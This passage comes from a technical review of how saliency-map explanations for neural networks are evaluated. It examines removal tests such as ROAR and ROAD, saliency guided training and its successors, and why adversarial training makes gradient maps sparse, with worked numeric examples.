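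With 90% of the pixels removed in SmoothGrad's order, the network classified birds almost as well as with whole pictures. This is surprising because a useless ranking should score about the same as a random one. It probably happened because Hooker and colleagues ranked the plain gradient and SmoothGrad by signed value. The remaining 10% of pixels were therefore those with the most negative gradients, and a strongly negative gradient also marks an influential pixel. The other test fits this explanation. On Birdsnap, keeping only the 10% of pixels with the highest SmoothGrad values gave 64.64% accuracy, keeping the lowest 10% gave 65.02%, and keeping a random 10% gave about 38%. Both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking held a lot of information, more than either end of the plain gradient's.

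The finding that SmoothGrad does worse than the plain gradient, and the plain gradient worse than random, depends a good deal on how the test treats negative values. When Hooker and colleagues squared single maps, which ranks features by size and ignores sign, the maps did slightly better than random. For Guided Backpropagation at 90% removal, squaring improved the result by 8.43 percentage points.

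But squaring alone gave much worse results than squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture. They left the reason for later work.

### The shape of the hole

Scattered holes do little harm because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared removing random pixels with removing a single random rectangle, neither chosen using a network, on CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. With half of each picture removed, retrained accuracy was 71% for random pixels and 28% for rectangles. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%. Because ROAR scores an explanation by how far accuracy falls, it would rate the random rectangle as an excellent explanation.

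They then blurred finished saliency maps slightly and ran ROAR again. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine maps and three removal levels. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby, which also clumps a map's high values together, improved it in 74. Without this processing, the roughness of the masks alone accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad were among the methods they compared, so some of the lead that Hooker and colleagues reported may come from the shape of the removed regions.

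Song and colleagues support this with the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the network. They also give a two-feature example in which a map loses all its information and scores better. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips and let the label equal x₁. Depending on the model it explains, the map ranks x₁ first half of the time and x₂ first the other half. Removing the top feature leaves a retrained classifier with 75% accuracy. If a fixed map that always ranks x₁ first replaces every map, accuracy drops to 50%. This is a better ROAR score, even though the fixed map is the same for every model and so contains no information about any of them.

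However, the inequality does not rule out that processing a map can improve its ranking of features. For example, reversing a map that ranks every feature in exactly the wrong order produces the best ranking without adding information about the network. Blurring could likewise improve a noisy map by averaging out its errors. The rectangles are stronger evidence of a fault in ROAR because they are clearly not denoised explanations.

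In ROAR tests on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that removing 70% of the pixels in the order given by integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not lower accuracy after retraining. Grad-CAM's coarse maps did slightly better than the detailed maps the paper proposes, but smoothing the detailed maps removed the difference. Rectified Gradient did best in Kim and colleagues' own retraining test, but in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), also on CIFAR-10, it did about as well as Guided Backpropagation and clearly worse than Grad-CAM.

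### Copies and leaks

Accuracy can also stay high when a map highlights exactly the right pixels. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the network uses only x₁. A faithful map ranks x₁ first. After ROAR removes x₁, the retrained network learns to use x₂, and accuracy doesn't change. Ismail and colleagues raise this objection to ROAR, but Hooker and colleagues had anticipated it and proposed testing many removal levels to catch the sudden drop when the last copy is removed. This helps only if the map also ranks x₂ highly, which a faithful map need not do, since the original network ignored x₂.

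Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the blanked-out region can itself reveal the label. Suppose the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The new network can still predict the label perfectly from the position of the blank, so the good map fails the test.

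To see how much this matters on real pictures, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using nothing but the masks, black where ROAR would remove a pixel and white elsewhere. With masks from integrated gradients averaged in the manner of SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. Their analysis splits the information that an altered picture x′ holds about the class C into three terms, where M is the mask and I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

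I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term on the right is the information the surviving pixels provide once the mask is known, and the test should measure only this term. The second is the information the mask provides on its own. The third cancels part of the second if the mask is hard to make out in the altered picture. When every hole has the same flat colour, a network can find the holes easily, so the third term is close to zero and cancels almost none of the second.

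Rong and colleagues make the removed pixels less conspicuous by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve a system of linear equations to get all the values at once. Because the resulting images look more like ordinary pictures, they could also skip the retraining, which cut the computing time by about 99%. They call the test remove and debias, or ROAD.

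The new filling changed the ranking of methods. With flat filling and retraining, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked last of four when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and first when the least relevant were removed first. With the new filling, it ranked first in both orders, followed by plain integrated gradients, the squared version and VarGrad. This is nearly the reverse of the ranking Hooker and colleagues found on larger images. The squared and VarGrad versions of Guided Backpropagation still did well, so squaring was not harmful in general.

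Across the study's eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining, and from 0.01 to 0.58 without. The improvement did not fully carry over to Food-101, where the correlation without retraining fell from 0.32 to −0.03, so the two orders gave unrelated rankings. ROAD doesn't fix the problem of shape either. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

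Under ROAR, a smooth map that outlines an object well can score better because removing the highlighted pixels leaves solid holes, but it can also score worse because the outline of those holes reveals the object's shape.

### Standard and adversarially trained networks

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the accuracy of a network retrained on only the top k% of pixels minus the accuracy of one retrained on only the bottom k%. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful.

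For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below about 40%. A simpler network did no better than chance on Fashion-MNIST but better than chance on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and the scores rose with the size of the alterations used in training. At k = 20% on CIFAR-10, three other standard architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while the adversarially trained versions scored around 15.

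To find out why, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. The digit is on top in a random half of the pictures. Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, yet their gradient maps highlighted both blocks. The maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

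Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient at one picture also marks places where other pictures have their digit, and they called this feature leakage. When they trained standard networks on pictures with the digit always on top, the square went dark in the maps, as the idea predicts. A small example shows how leakage can arise. Suppose an input has ten coordinates, all zero except for one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 and gives the label. The function

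f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is 1 for all five coordinates, whichever of them holds the signal, and 0 for the rest. Shah and colleagues proved that an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can learn a classifier with the same property.

The gradient in this example is accurate, because putting a 1 in any of the five positions would change the output, but it doesn't show which coordinate produced the current output. On BlockMNIST, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients also highlighted the square, so averaging or masking the gradient did not remove the leak. Occlusion, which covers small patches and records the actual change in the score, highlighted the square too. This suggests the square did affect the network's score, even if it rarely changed the decision. The unchanged predictions are therefore weaker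 evidence that the square was irrelevant to the network than they first appear.

### What to put in the hole

Handwritten digits seem to avoid this problem, since most of an MNIST image is plain black background. Ismail and colleagues tested an ordinary MNIST network by replacing the most salient pixels with black, replacing them with the average pixel value, or using the average value and retraining. The three procedures produced clearly different accuracy curves. Ismail and colleagues treat the results from black filling as correct, because black is known to be uninformative here, and conclude that the other two procedures can be unreliable. They then used black filling to score their own training method.

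Black is not quite neutral even on MNIST. Erasing the left-hand strokes of an 8 leaves a 3, which gives the network evidence for a different digit instead of just removing evidence for the 8. Painting black pixels black also changes nothing, so if a network recognises a 3 partly by the empty space on its left, the test can't show this, and a map that marks the empty space will look wrong.

Medical scans have no such convenient background. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, worked with a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches in the order given by several kinds of map and filled the gaps with black, with white or with the lowest intensity in the scan. They also used attention masking, which leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculations so that nothing has to replace it. These are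 some of the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black filling, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, no different in practice from the random order. With attention masking, the best two scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. This gap appeared because the random order's score rose, while the best methods' scores hardly changed. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans and apparently ruined the prediction wherever it was placed. A network that spread its confidence evenly over the three classes would score 0.333 throughout, close to every score with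 black filling.

The study also includes a case where a sharper map scored worse. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM intended to be more faithful, multiplies each position by its own gradient instead of an average. On the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than those of HiResCAM and the other methods, but Grad-CAM scored better under all four fillings and on insertion (0.637 against 0.583). This is weak evidence about the two methods in general, because it comes from one network, which classified only 57% of 116 test scans correctly. But it is consistent with the brain tumour study, where maps that more often landed on the tumour scored worse on deletion.

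### Which results hold up

The advantage of adversarially trained networks has been reproduced under more changes of procedure than any other result here. Shah and colleagues found it again with different architectures and retraining settings, with the gradient of the loss instead of the logit, and with removed pixels replaced by random noise instead of black. Without retraining, the advantage remained for ResNets but disappeared for simpler networks, where standard training also scored well. Experiments on BlockMNIST, which do not rely on ROAR, also favor adversarially trained networks. However, these results come from changing the network, so they do not support cleaning the saliency map of an unchanged network.

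SmoothGrad seems more likely than not to be a modest improvement on a single gradient. The claim that it is worse does not hold up, because it depends on removing pixels by signed value, and the result reverses when the top pixels are kept instead of removed. SmoothGrad also scored better than plain integrated gradients under ROAD on CIFAR-10, and better than the plain gradient in Muzellec and colleagues' tests on ImageNet.

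Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad have the strongest results, but those results are less certain. Both methods scored best on all three of Hooker and colleagues' datasets and did well in Muzellec and colleagues' tests, which involved no retraining. But both protocols may reward maps that remove pixels in compact patches, and with integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, both methods fell behind the unsmoothed map once Rong and colleagues had reduced the leak. Comparing them with equally smooth maps that ignore the network, such as random blobs of the same size and shape, would show how much of their lead comes from the shape of the patches.

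## Training with low-gradient inputs masked

Adversarial training, which produced the steadiest gains in removal tests, changes the network to make it robust, and any improvement in its saliency maps is a side effect. Saliency guided training changes the network specifically to improve its maps. Ismail and colleagues designed it to reduce gradient noise while keeping the network about as accurate. Each training step ranks the features by gradient, replaces the lowest k to turn the input x into a masked input x̃, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

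L = CE(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)).

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p·ln(p/p̃), where p and p̃ are the class probabilities for the original and masked inputs. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Ismail and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout and masked half of the features in every image experiment.

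### One training step in numbers

Take a classifier with two classes and four inputs between 0 and 1. Its score for the correct class is

3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 2x₄,

and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1) the score is 2.5, the probability is 0.924 and the cross-entropy is 0.079.

The gradient of the score is (3, 1, 0.5, −2). If k is 2 and features are ranked by the absolute value of their gradients, the step masks x₂ and x₃. If the random replacements are 0.2 and 0.4, the score falls to 1.4 and the probability to 0.802, which gives a KL divergence of 0.058 and a total loss of 0.137. The table shows the weights after one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, with and without the KL term.

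| Input | Weight before | After, cross-entropy only | After, with the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 3.076 | 3.121 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1.076 | 1.023 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.548 |
| x₄ | −2 | −1.924 | −1.879 |

Cross-entropy alone would raise all four weights equally, because that makes the correct class more probable. The KL term cancels about 70% of the increase for x₂ and adds about 60% to the increase for x₁. If this happens over many steps, the classifier relies relatively more on x₁ and less on x₂.

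The step does not check whether x₂ carries evidence about the label. It masks x₂ because the classifier currently responds to it less than to x₁ and x₄, and then trains the classifier to respond to x₂ even less.

### Signed or absolute gradients

The example ranked the gradients by absolute value, but the algorithm that Ismail and colleagues published ranks them by signed value. The two lowest signed values in the example are −2 and 0.5, so the algorithm would mask x₄ and x₃. It would then penalise the classifier for depending on x₄, its second most influential input, and leave the less influential x₂ unmasked.

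The difference could be large in practice. If half of an image's gradients are negative and half are positive, masking the lowest half of a signed ranking removes every pixel with a negative gradient, starting with the most negative. The network would then learn to ignore changes that lower the class score.

The paper's wording better fits a ranking by absolute value. It describes the masked features as having small and potentially noisy gradients, and a figure caption includes very small values, apparently meaning strongly negative ones, among the informative gradients. Later descriptions differ: *Does Saliency-Based Training Bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?* (Karkehabadi, 2023) describes sorting by magnitude, while *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique, 2024) describes sorting in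 ascending order. Two teams that followed these descriptions literally would train different networks while using the same name for the method.

### Results on images and text

Guided training had little effect on accuracy in Ismail and colleagues' image experiments. Accuracy went from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST, from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 96.9% on photographs of 260 bird species. The gradient maps had less background noise and a larger gap between the highest values and the rest.

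In the MNIST removal test with black filling, the area under the accuracy curve fell from 3360 to 1818, where lower is better. Ordinary training followed by guided fine-tuning gave 2259. The curves also became steeper for every other gradient-based saliency method tested.

For text, they trained recurrent networks on three tasks from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. ERASER uses two scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the highest-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, so lower is better. Both are averages over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

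On Movie Reviews (classifying reviews as positive or negative), comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.8%, but with 200 test reviews the difference is about two reviews. Random selections of words had better sufficiency than every saliency method on FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and e-SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

That second result is unexpected for guided training, because the KL term rewards something similar to sufficiency. The best replacement rule that Ismail and colleagues found for text overwrote each low-ranked word with the last high-ranked word before it, so training taught the network to keep its prediction when mostly high-ranked words remained. A guided network should therefore do well when a test keeps only those words. Short inputs may explain part of the failure on e-SNLI, where the average input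 has 16 words and the top 1% and top 5% both come to less than one word. This explanation is much weaker for FEVER, where inputs average 327 words.

The e-SNLI experiments in *UNIREX* (2021) include a baseline labelled SGT, the usual abbreviation for saliency guided training. Compared with plain gradients, SGT had slightly worse comprehensiveness (0.288 against 0.313) and slightly better sufficiency (0.361 against 0.380). The standard deviations of the SGT scores were 0.025 and 0.038, so neither difference is convincing.

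### Time series with known informative features

The synthetic time series provide a more direct test because Ismail and colleagues chose which region of each input was informative. Each example is a grid of 50 time steps by 50 features. They added 1 to the values in the informative region for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The region's size, shape and position varied across ten datasets. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy with either kind of training.

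They measured precision, which rewards a map for placing its high scores on informative values, and recall, which rewards it for covering all of them. They then subtracted the results of a random map. Averaging their published results for the plain gradient over the ten datasets gives:

| Network | Precision, ordinary | Precision, guided | Recall, ordinary | Recall, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
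| Temporal convolutional network | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| LSTM with attention to inputs | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| LSTM | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the series one step at a time. The version with attention to inputs can also use earlier time steps directly. Guided training clearly helped this version and the convolutional network, but the gradients of the ordinary LSTM and the transformer were less precise than a random map under either kind of training.

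Ismail and colleagues write that guided training improved recall but not precision for transformers. Averaged over the datasets, however, recall fell for four of the six saliency methods and barely changed for the other two. Precision fell for five of the six.

The results for convolutional networks are the best evidence that guided training makes a network respond less to uninformative parts of the input. A plain gradient exactly measures the network's response to tiny changes in the input, so if its values become relatively larger on the informative region, the network has become relatively more sensitive to tiny changes there. The gradient doesn't measure the response to larger changes. There were also exceptions among the convolutional networks. On the Positional Time dataset, precision fell for all six saliency methods, in the worst case from 0.237 to 0.035.

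The masked share k also varied, from 2% to 90%. On the Moving Small Middle dataset, k was 5% for both LSTMs but 80% for the convolutional network, although 91% of the values were uninformative in every case. The right k therefore can't be set from the amount of irrelevant input alone, and ordinary data has no labels showing which inputs are relevant that could be used to tune it.

Training took about three times as long as usual. Most of the extra time comes from the added work in each step, since the number of passes through the CIFAR-10 training data rose only from 118 to 124. Fine-tuning took 70 passes, so it could be more practical for large datasets.

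### Comparing the maps of two different networks

The removal curve on MNIST is steeper after guided training, but the maps being compared come from two different networks. The steeper curve may therefore be due to differences between the networks rather than to more faithful maps.

Suppose an input has five pixels that all equal the label, which is +1 or −1. Network A averages the five pixels, and network B uses only the first. On intact inputs, both always give the same correct answer. The gradient of A is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the gradient of B is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and both describe their networks perfectly. Replacing pixels with 0 gives these accuracies in percent:

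| Pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, any order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| Network B, correct map | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Network B, used pixel ranked second | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 65 |

B scores much better than A although neither map contains an error. Even a map of B that wrongly ranks an unused pixel first (last row) scores better than the perfect map of A.

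Guided training may well move a network from A towards B. The KL term is small when low-gradient features can be replaced without changing the prediction, and one way to achieve this is for the network to rely on fewer features. The removal curve would then be steeper because the network has less remaining evidence to use. The map would also look cleaner, which would accurately reflect the network's use of fewer features.

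Comparing each map with other rankings for the same network would help. On network B, a random order has an average area of 75, the correct order 55 and the flawed order 65, so the flawed map achieves half of the possible improvement. On network A, every order gives 95, so the test can't evaluate its map. Ismail and colleagues plot a random baseline next to their curves, but they list the MNIST areas without adjusting for it.

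A better test would be to alter each feature slightly or replace it, record how much the output changes, and check how well the gradient map predicts the ranking of these effects. Running this test separately on each network would compare the accuracy of the maps without favoring fragile networks.

Such a study would also need several networks of each kind, because retraining the same network can change its maps a lot. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared two separately trained copies of Inception v3. For the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the structural similarity between the copies' maps was below 0.5. Noise lowers this measure, so the scores may understate how similar the copies' evidence was. Still, a difference between one ordinary network and one guided network could come partly from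 the random start of training.

Even if guided training passed these tests, it would produce a network that is easier to explain rather than a better explanation of an existing network. A hospital choosing which classifier to deploy might reasonably prefer the guided one if it is as accurate. But if a bank has already rejected a loan application using an ordinary network, retraining wouldn't help explain the rejection, because a clean map of the new network doesn't show why the old one made its decision. Fine-tuning has the same limitation, since it also changes the weights.

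### Flat evidence and steep shortcuts

Guided training uses the gradient to choose which inputs to mask, so it can mask an important input whose gradient is small. In the earlier saturated example, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.01·x₂ at (2, 2), a guided step with k = 1 masks x₁ because its gradient is zero. If the random replacement is 0.5, the output falls from 1.02 to 0.52, and the KL term penalises the network for depending on its most important input.

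If another feature carries the same evidence, the network can switch to it and drop x₁. If x₁ is the only evidence, cross-entropy penalizes dropping it, but the network could learn a different function instead. For example, x₁/2 + 0.01·x₂ also gives 1.02 at (2, 2), and its gradient is (0.5, 0.01). The next step would then mask x₂, and the KL term would be almost zero.

Guided training has made the network stop using good evidence in the first case, and in the second it has fixed the map by removing the saturation from the network. Both outcomes can leave accuracy on intact inputs unchanged and make the removal curve steeper, so the usual results don't show which one occurred.

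A shortcut with large gradients has the opposite problem. A network that relies on the grey square in Decoy MNIST probably has large gradients there, so guided training would keep the square and mask parts of the digit. This could make the network more dependent on the shortcut. Guided training would also leave a suppressor variable with a large gradient unmasked, but keeping that variable protects accuracy.

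*Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) therefore goes too far in saying that guided training ensures a model focuses on the most diagnostically relevant features. The procedure favours the features the network already responds to most, which include hospital markings on a scan if the network has learned to use them. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) combines guided training with adversarial training. Guesmi and colleagues describe the adversarial training as the part intended to eliminate shortcuts, while guided training filters out other irrelevant features.

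### SMOOT and SaliencyDecor

One of the first successors addressed the fixed value of k. In *SMOOT*, Karkehabadi, Homayoun and Sasan (2023) masked the highest-gradient pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures and expected performance to fall steadily, but for 16% of the test pictures it rose at first. They concluded that the network was using irrelevant pixels and that the best k differs from picture to picture.

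At least some of these cases have a simpler explanation. A positive gradient means that making the pixel brighter raises the score. If masking replaces a dark pixel with a brighter value, the score should therefore rise, and the pixel may still be highly relevant.

SMOOT starts by masking half of each picture and then adjusts the amount after every pass through the training data. It computes

δ = α·δ₁ + (1 − α)·δ₂,

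where δ₁ is the change that masking causes in the highest class probability and δ₂ is the average change in the next few. If δ is positive, the method masks more of that picture next time, and if it is negative, it masks less, always between 20% and 80%. The rule uses the highest probability whether or not it belongs to the correct class. Masking that makes the network more confident in a wrong answer therefore counts in favour of more masking.

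SaliencyDecor (Karkehabadi et al., 2026) keeps the KL term and adds a penalty for correlated internal features. It rescales and recombines these features in groups of 64 to make them uncorrelated while keeping them close to their original form. It also explicitly ranks the input by absolute gradient and masks only 25% of it.

Both studies compared their method with ordinary and guided training on MNIST. The table shows areas under the removal curve, with the percentage change from ordinary to guided training in brackets. The studies use different scales, so only relative changes are comparable.

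| Study | Ordinary | Guided | New variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues | 3360 | 1818 (−46%) | 2259 (fine-tuned) |
| SMOOT | 36.35 | 34.67 (−5%) | 33.16 |
| SaliencyDecor | 5353 | 4459 (−17%) | 3707 |

These are the closest thing to independent replications of the original result, since no research group appears to have published a study devoted to replicating it. They found an effect in the same direction but not of the same size. The difference between 46% and 5% is especially hard to explain because SMOOT used a similar small network, the same masked share and the same λ. On Fashion-MNIST, guided training reduced SMOOT's area by only 2%, from 40.79 to 39.91.

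SaliencyDecor's smaller effect may be partly due to its milder settings. It gave the KL term a weight of 0.1 instead of 1 and used the same hyperparameters across experiments.

Guided training lowered accuracy in some experiments and raised it in others. In the SaliencyDecor experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.6% with ordinary training, 92.8% with guided training and 95.1% with SaliencyDecor. An older decorrelation technique without guided masking reached 81.4%. Karkehabadi and colleagues found that guided training raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 95.65% to 96.05% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.75% to 78.10% on CIFAR-100. SMOOT raised these figures further, to 96.35% and 79.65%.

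Better accuracy is useful in itself, and randomly altered inputs often improve training because they make examples harder to memorise. A control that masks random pixels and keeps the KL term would show whether the gradient ranking contributes anything beyond this effect. The accuracy of the SaliencyDecor networks also barely depended on the masked share, at 95.12% with 25% masked, 94.75% with 50% and 94.96% with 75%.

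The evidence about the maps is weaker for larger pictures. For Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, Karkehabadi and colleagues show example maps from SMOOT and plots of how widely the gradient values spread. They treat a wider spread as a sign of better maps, but multiplying every score in a network by ten also makes its gradients ten times as widely spread, without changing the pixels' ranking.

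### Guided networks under attack

If guided training makes a network ignore irrelevant pixels, an attacker might have fewer pixels to exploit. Two studies tested this with attacks that use the gradient to alter every pixel slightly and reached opposite conclusions.

Karkehabadi trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with half of the pixels masked. These guided networks were less accurate under attack than ordinary networks. The proposed explanation is that guided training concentrates large gradients on the object, so an attacker can tell which pixels to target.

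Guesmi and colleagues found the reverse. On MNIST, under a one-step attack that changed each pixel by 0.25, accuracy was 27.9% for an ordinary network, 51.8% for a guided network with 30% of the features masked, and 44.3% for one with 50% masked. On CIFAR-10, guided networks gained more than 20 percentage points under a weaker version of the same attack. These results are averages of five tests.

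The share of pixels masked can't explain the disagreement, because both studies masked 50% on MNIST. The networks and the training procedures differed, and either could matter. Relying on fewer pixels also has no obvious effect on vulnerability to this kind of attack. In a linear model, changing each pixel by up to ε can move the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for both the averaging network A above (5 × 0.2) and network B, which uses a single pixel, so they are equally vulnerable.

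The positive results may also overstate the networks' robustness. Guided training is meant to push many gradients towards zero, and all the attacks in both studies follow the gradient. The attacks may therefore fail because of "gradient masking" in the security sense rather than because the network is robust. Attacks that don't use the network's gradients, or that reuse pictures altered to fool an ordinary network, would show whether this happened.

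One baseline in the second study adds to the doubt. Under a stronger attack that takes many small steps and changes each pixel by up to 0.2, the ordinary MNIST network reached 16.4% accuracy and the guided network 49.1%. A network with adversarial training, a standard defence, reached only 8.3%. It had been trained against the one-step attack, and Guesmi and colleagues note that this defence weakens when the attacker uses a different method. We can therefore infer little from this comparison about how guided training would fare against well-executed adversarial training.

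They also combined the two approaches. Their method alters an image to mislead the network, then masks the altered image's low-gradient pixels and penalises any difference between the predictions on the masked and clean images. It reached 55.7% under the stronger attack. They looked at examples and judged its maps cleaner than those from adversarial training, but this doesn't establish whether the maps also became more faithful.

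## Other training methods that reduce the response to irrelevant input

Saliency guided training replaces input features that have low gradients with random values. Adversarial training searches for the small change, anywhere in the input, that most raises the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. Its purpose is robustness, but it also makes gradient maps sparser. Some researchers have adapted it to target the map directly. Others filter the gradients that the network learns from, or hide part of the input before the network classifies it.

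### Why adversarial training makes gradients sparse

Most attacks may change each pixel by at most ε. If gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel i and δᵢ is the change to that pixel, a small attack raises the loss by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. The attacker does best by moving every pixel the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss by

ε · Σ |gᵢ|.

If the gradient is (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the worst change to the input is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.45. Adversarial training therefore has roughly the same effect as adding the gradient's L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) to the training loss.

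This sum favours gradients of exactly zero. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, one feature x₁ equals y, and a weaker feature x₂ equals y/2. A linear model that outputs y must have weights with w₁ + w₂/2 = 1. The sum of absolute weights is lowest at (1, 0), which drops the weaker feature. If the attack is instead limited by its Euclidean length, the penalty becomes the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is lowest at (0.8, 0.4), so the model keeps both features.

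Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) derive this correspondence for neural networks in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*. The error grows with ε² and with the curvature of the loss. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) had already proved that adversarial training gives sparse integrated gradients in one-layer networks.

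Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They let the network and the training set grow while the attack shrinks at a suitable rate. In this limit, training selects one of the most accurate classifiers, the one that minimizes a combination of average L1 gradient norm and complexity. The proof covers a training objective that matches adversarial training only for certain losses. It also assumes that data can occur anywhere in the input space, which is not true of photographs.

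A direct gradient penalty should work about as well if the approximation captures everything that matters. Gong and colleagues tried one, but the maps stayed unstructured, which they attributed to the difficulty of optimising the penalty. Another possible reason is that the penalty measures only a slope, rather than the effect of an actual change as an attack does. Adding random noise during training cleaned the maps somewhat, but less than adversarial changes did. They judged both comparisons by eye.

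### Sparse gradients on the background

A small change to the example makes the model ignore the object. If x₁ = y comes from the object and x₂ = 2y comes from a background that happens to match the label in training, the weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the penalty is smallest at (0, 0.5). The sparse map correctly shows that the model uses only the background.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied adversarial training in linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. Training increased reliance on spurious features when the attack's total Euclidean size was limited, because using more features forces the attacker to spread a perturbation of the same size more thinly. When the limit applied to each feature separately, reliance increased only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the useful ones.

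They then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks, including one with swapped backgrounds. These classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did, especially after training against Euclidean attacks. This is compatible with the BlockMNIST result, where adversarially trained networks stopped highlighting the meaningless square, because backgrounds often carry evidence about the label and the square carried none. Adversarial training seems to suppress useless input better than misleading input.

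The chest X-ray experiments in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* look more encouraging at first. The task was to detect COVID-19, scored by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random positive scan ranks above a random negative one. On an external test set, an ordinary network's score fell from 0.82 to 0.75. The score rose from 0.76 to 0.81 with adversarial training, and from 0.80 to 0.82 with both adversarial training and masking of low-gradient pixels.

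However, the external positives came from public online sources and the negatives from healthy people at a single American hospital. The paper acknowledges that this makes the external test easier. A classifier could also separate the two groups partly by differences in how the images were made, so a better score is not good evidence that it had stopped using shortcuts.

### Changing the norm

Gong and colleagues used the correspondence between attacks and penalties to design other kinds of saliency map. Their group-norm version limits the Euclidean length of the attack within each patch of the image, which tends to push the gradients of whole patches towards zero. Their elastic-net version penalises squared gradients as well as absolute ones, to make the choice of highlighted pixels more stable.

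The table shows some of their results for an EfficientNet classifier on Imagenette. The Gini index measures sparsity. DiffROAR, the retraining test introduced earlier, is higher when the top-ranked pixels are more informative than the bottom-ranked ones.

| Training | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.53 | 1.81 | 89.04 |
| L1 norm, ε = 0.01 | 56.73 | 2.95 | 90.46 |
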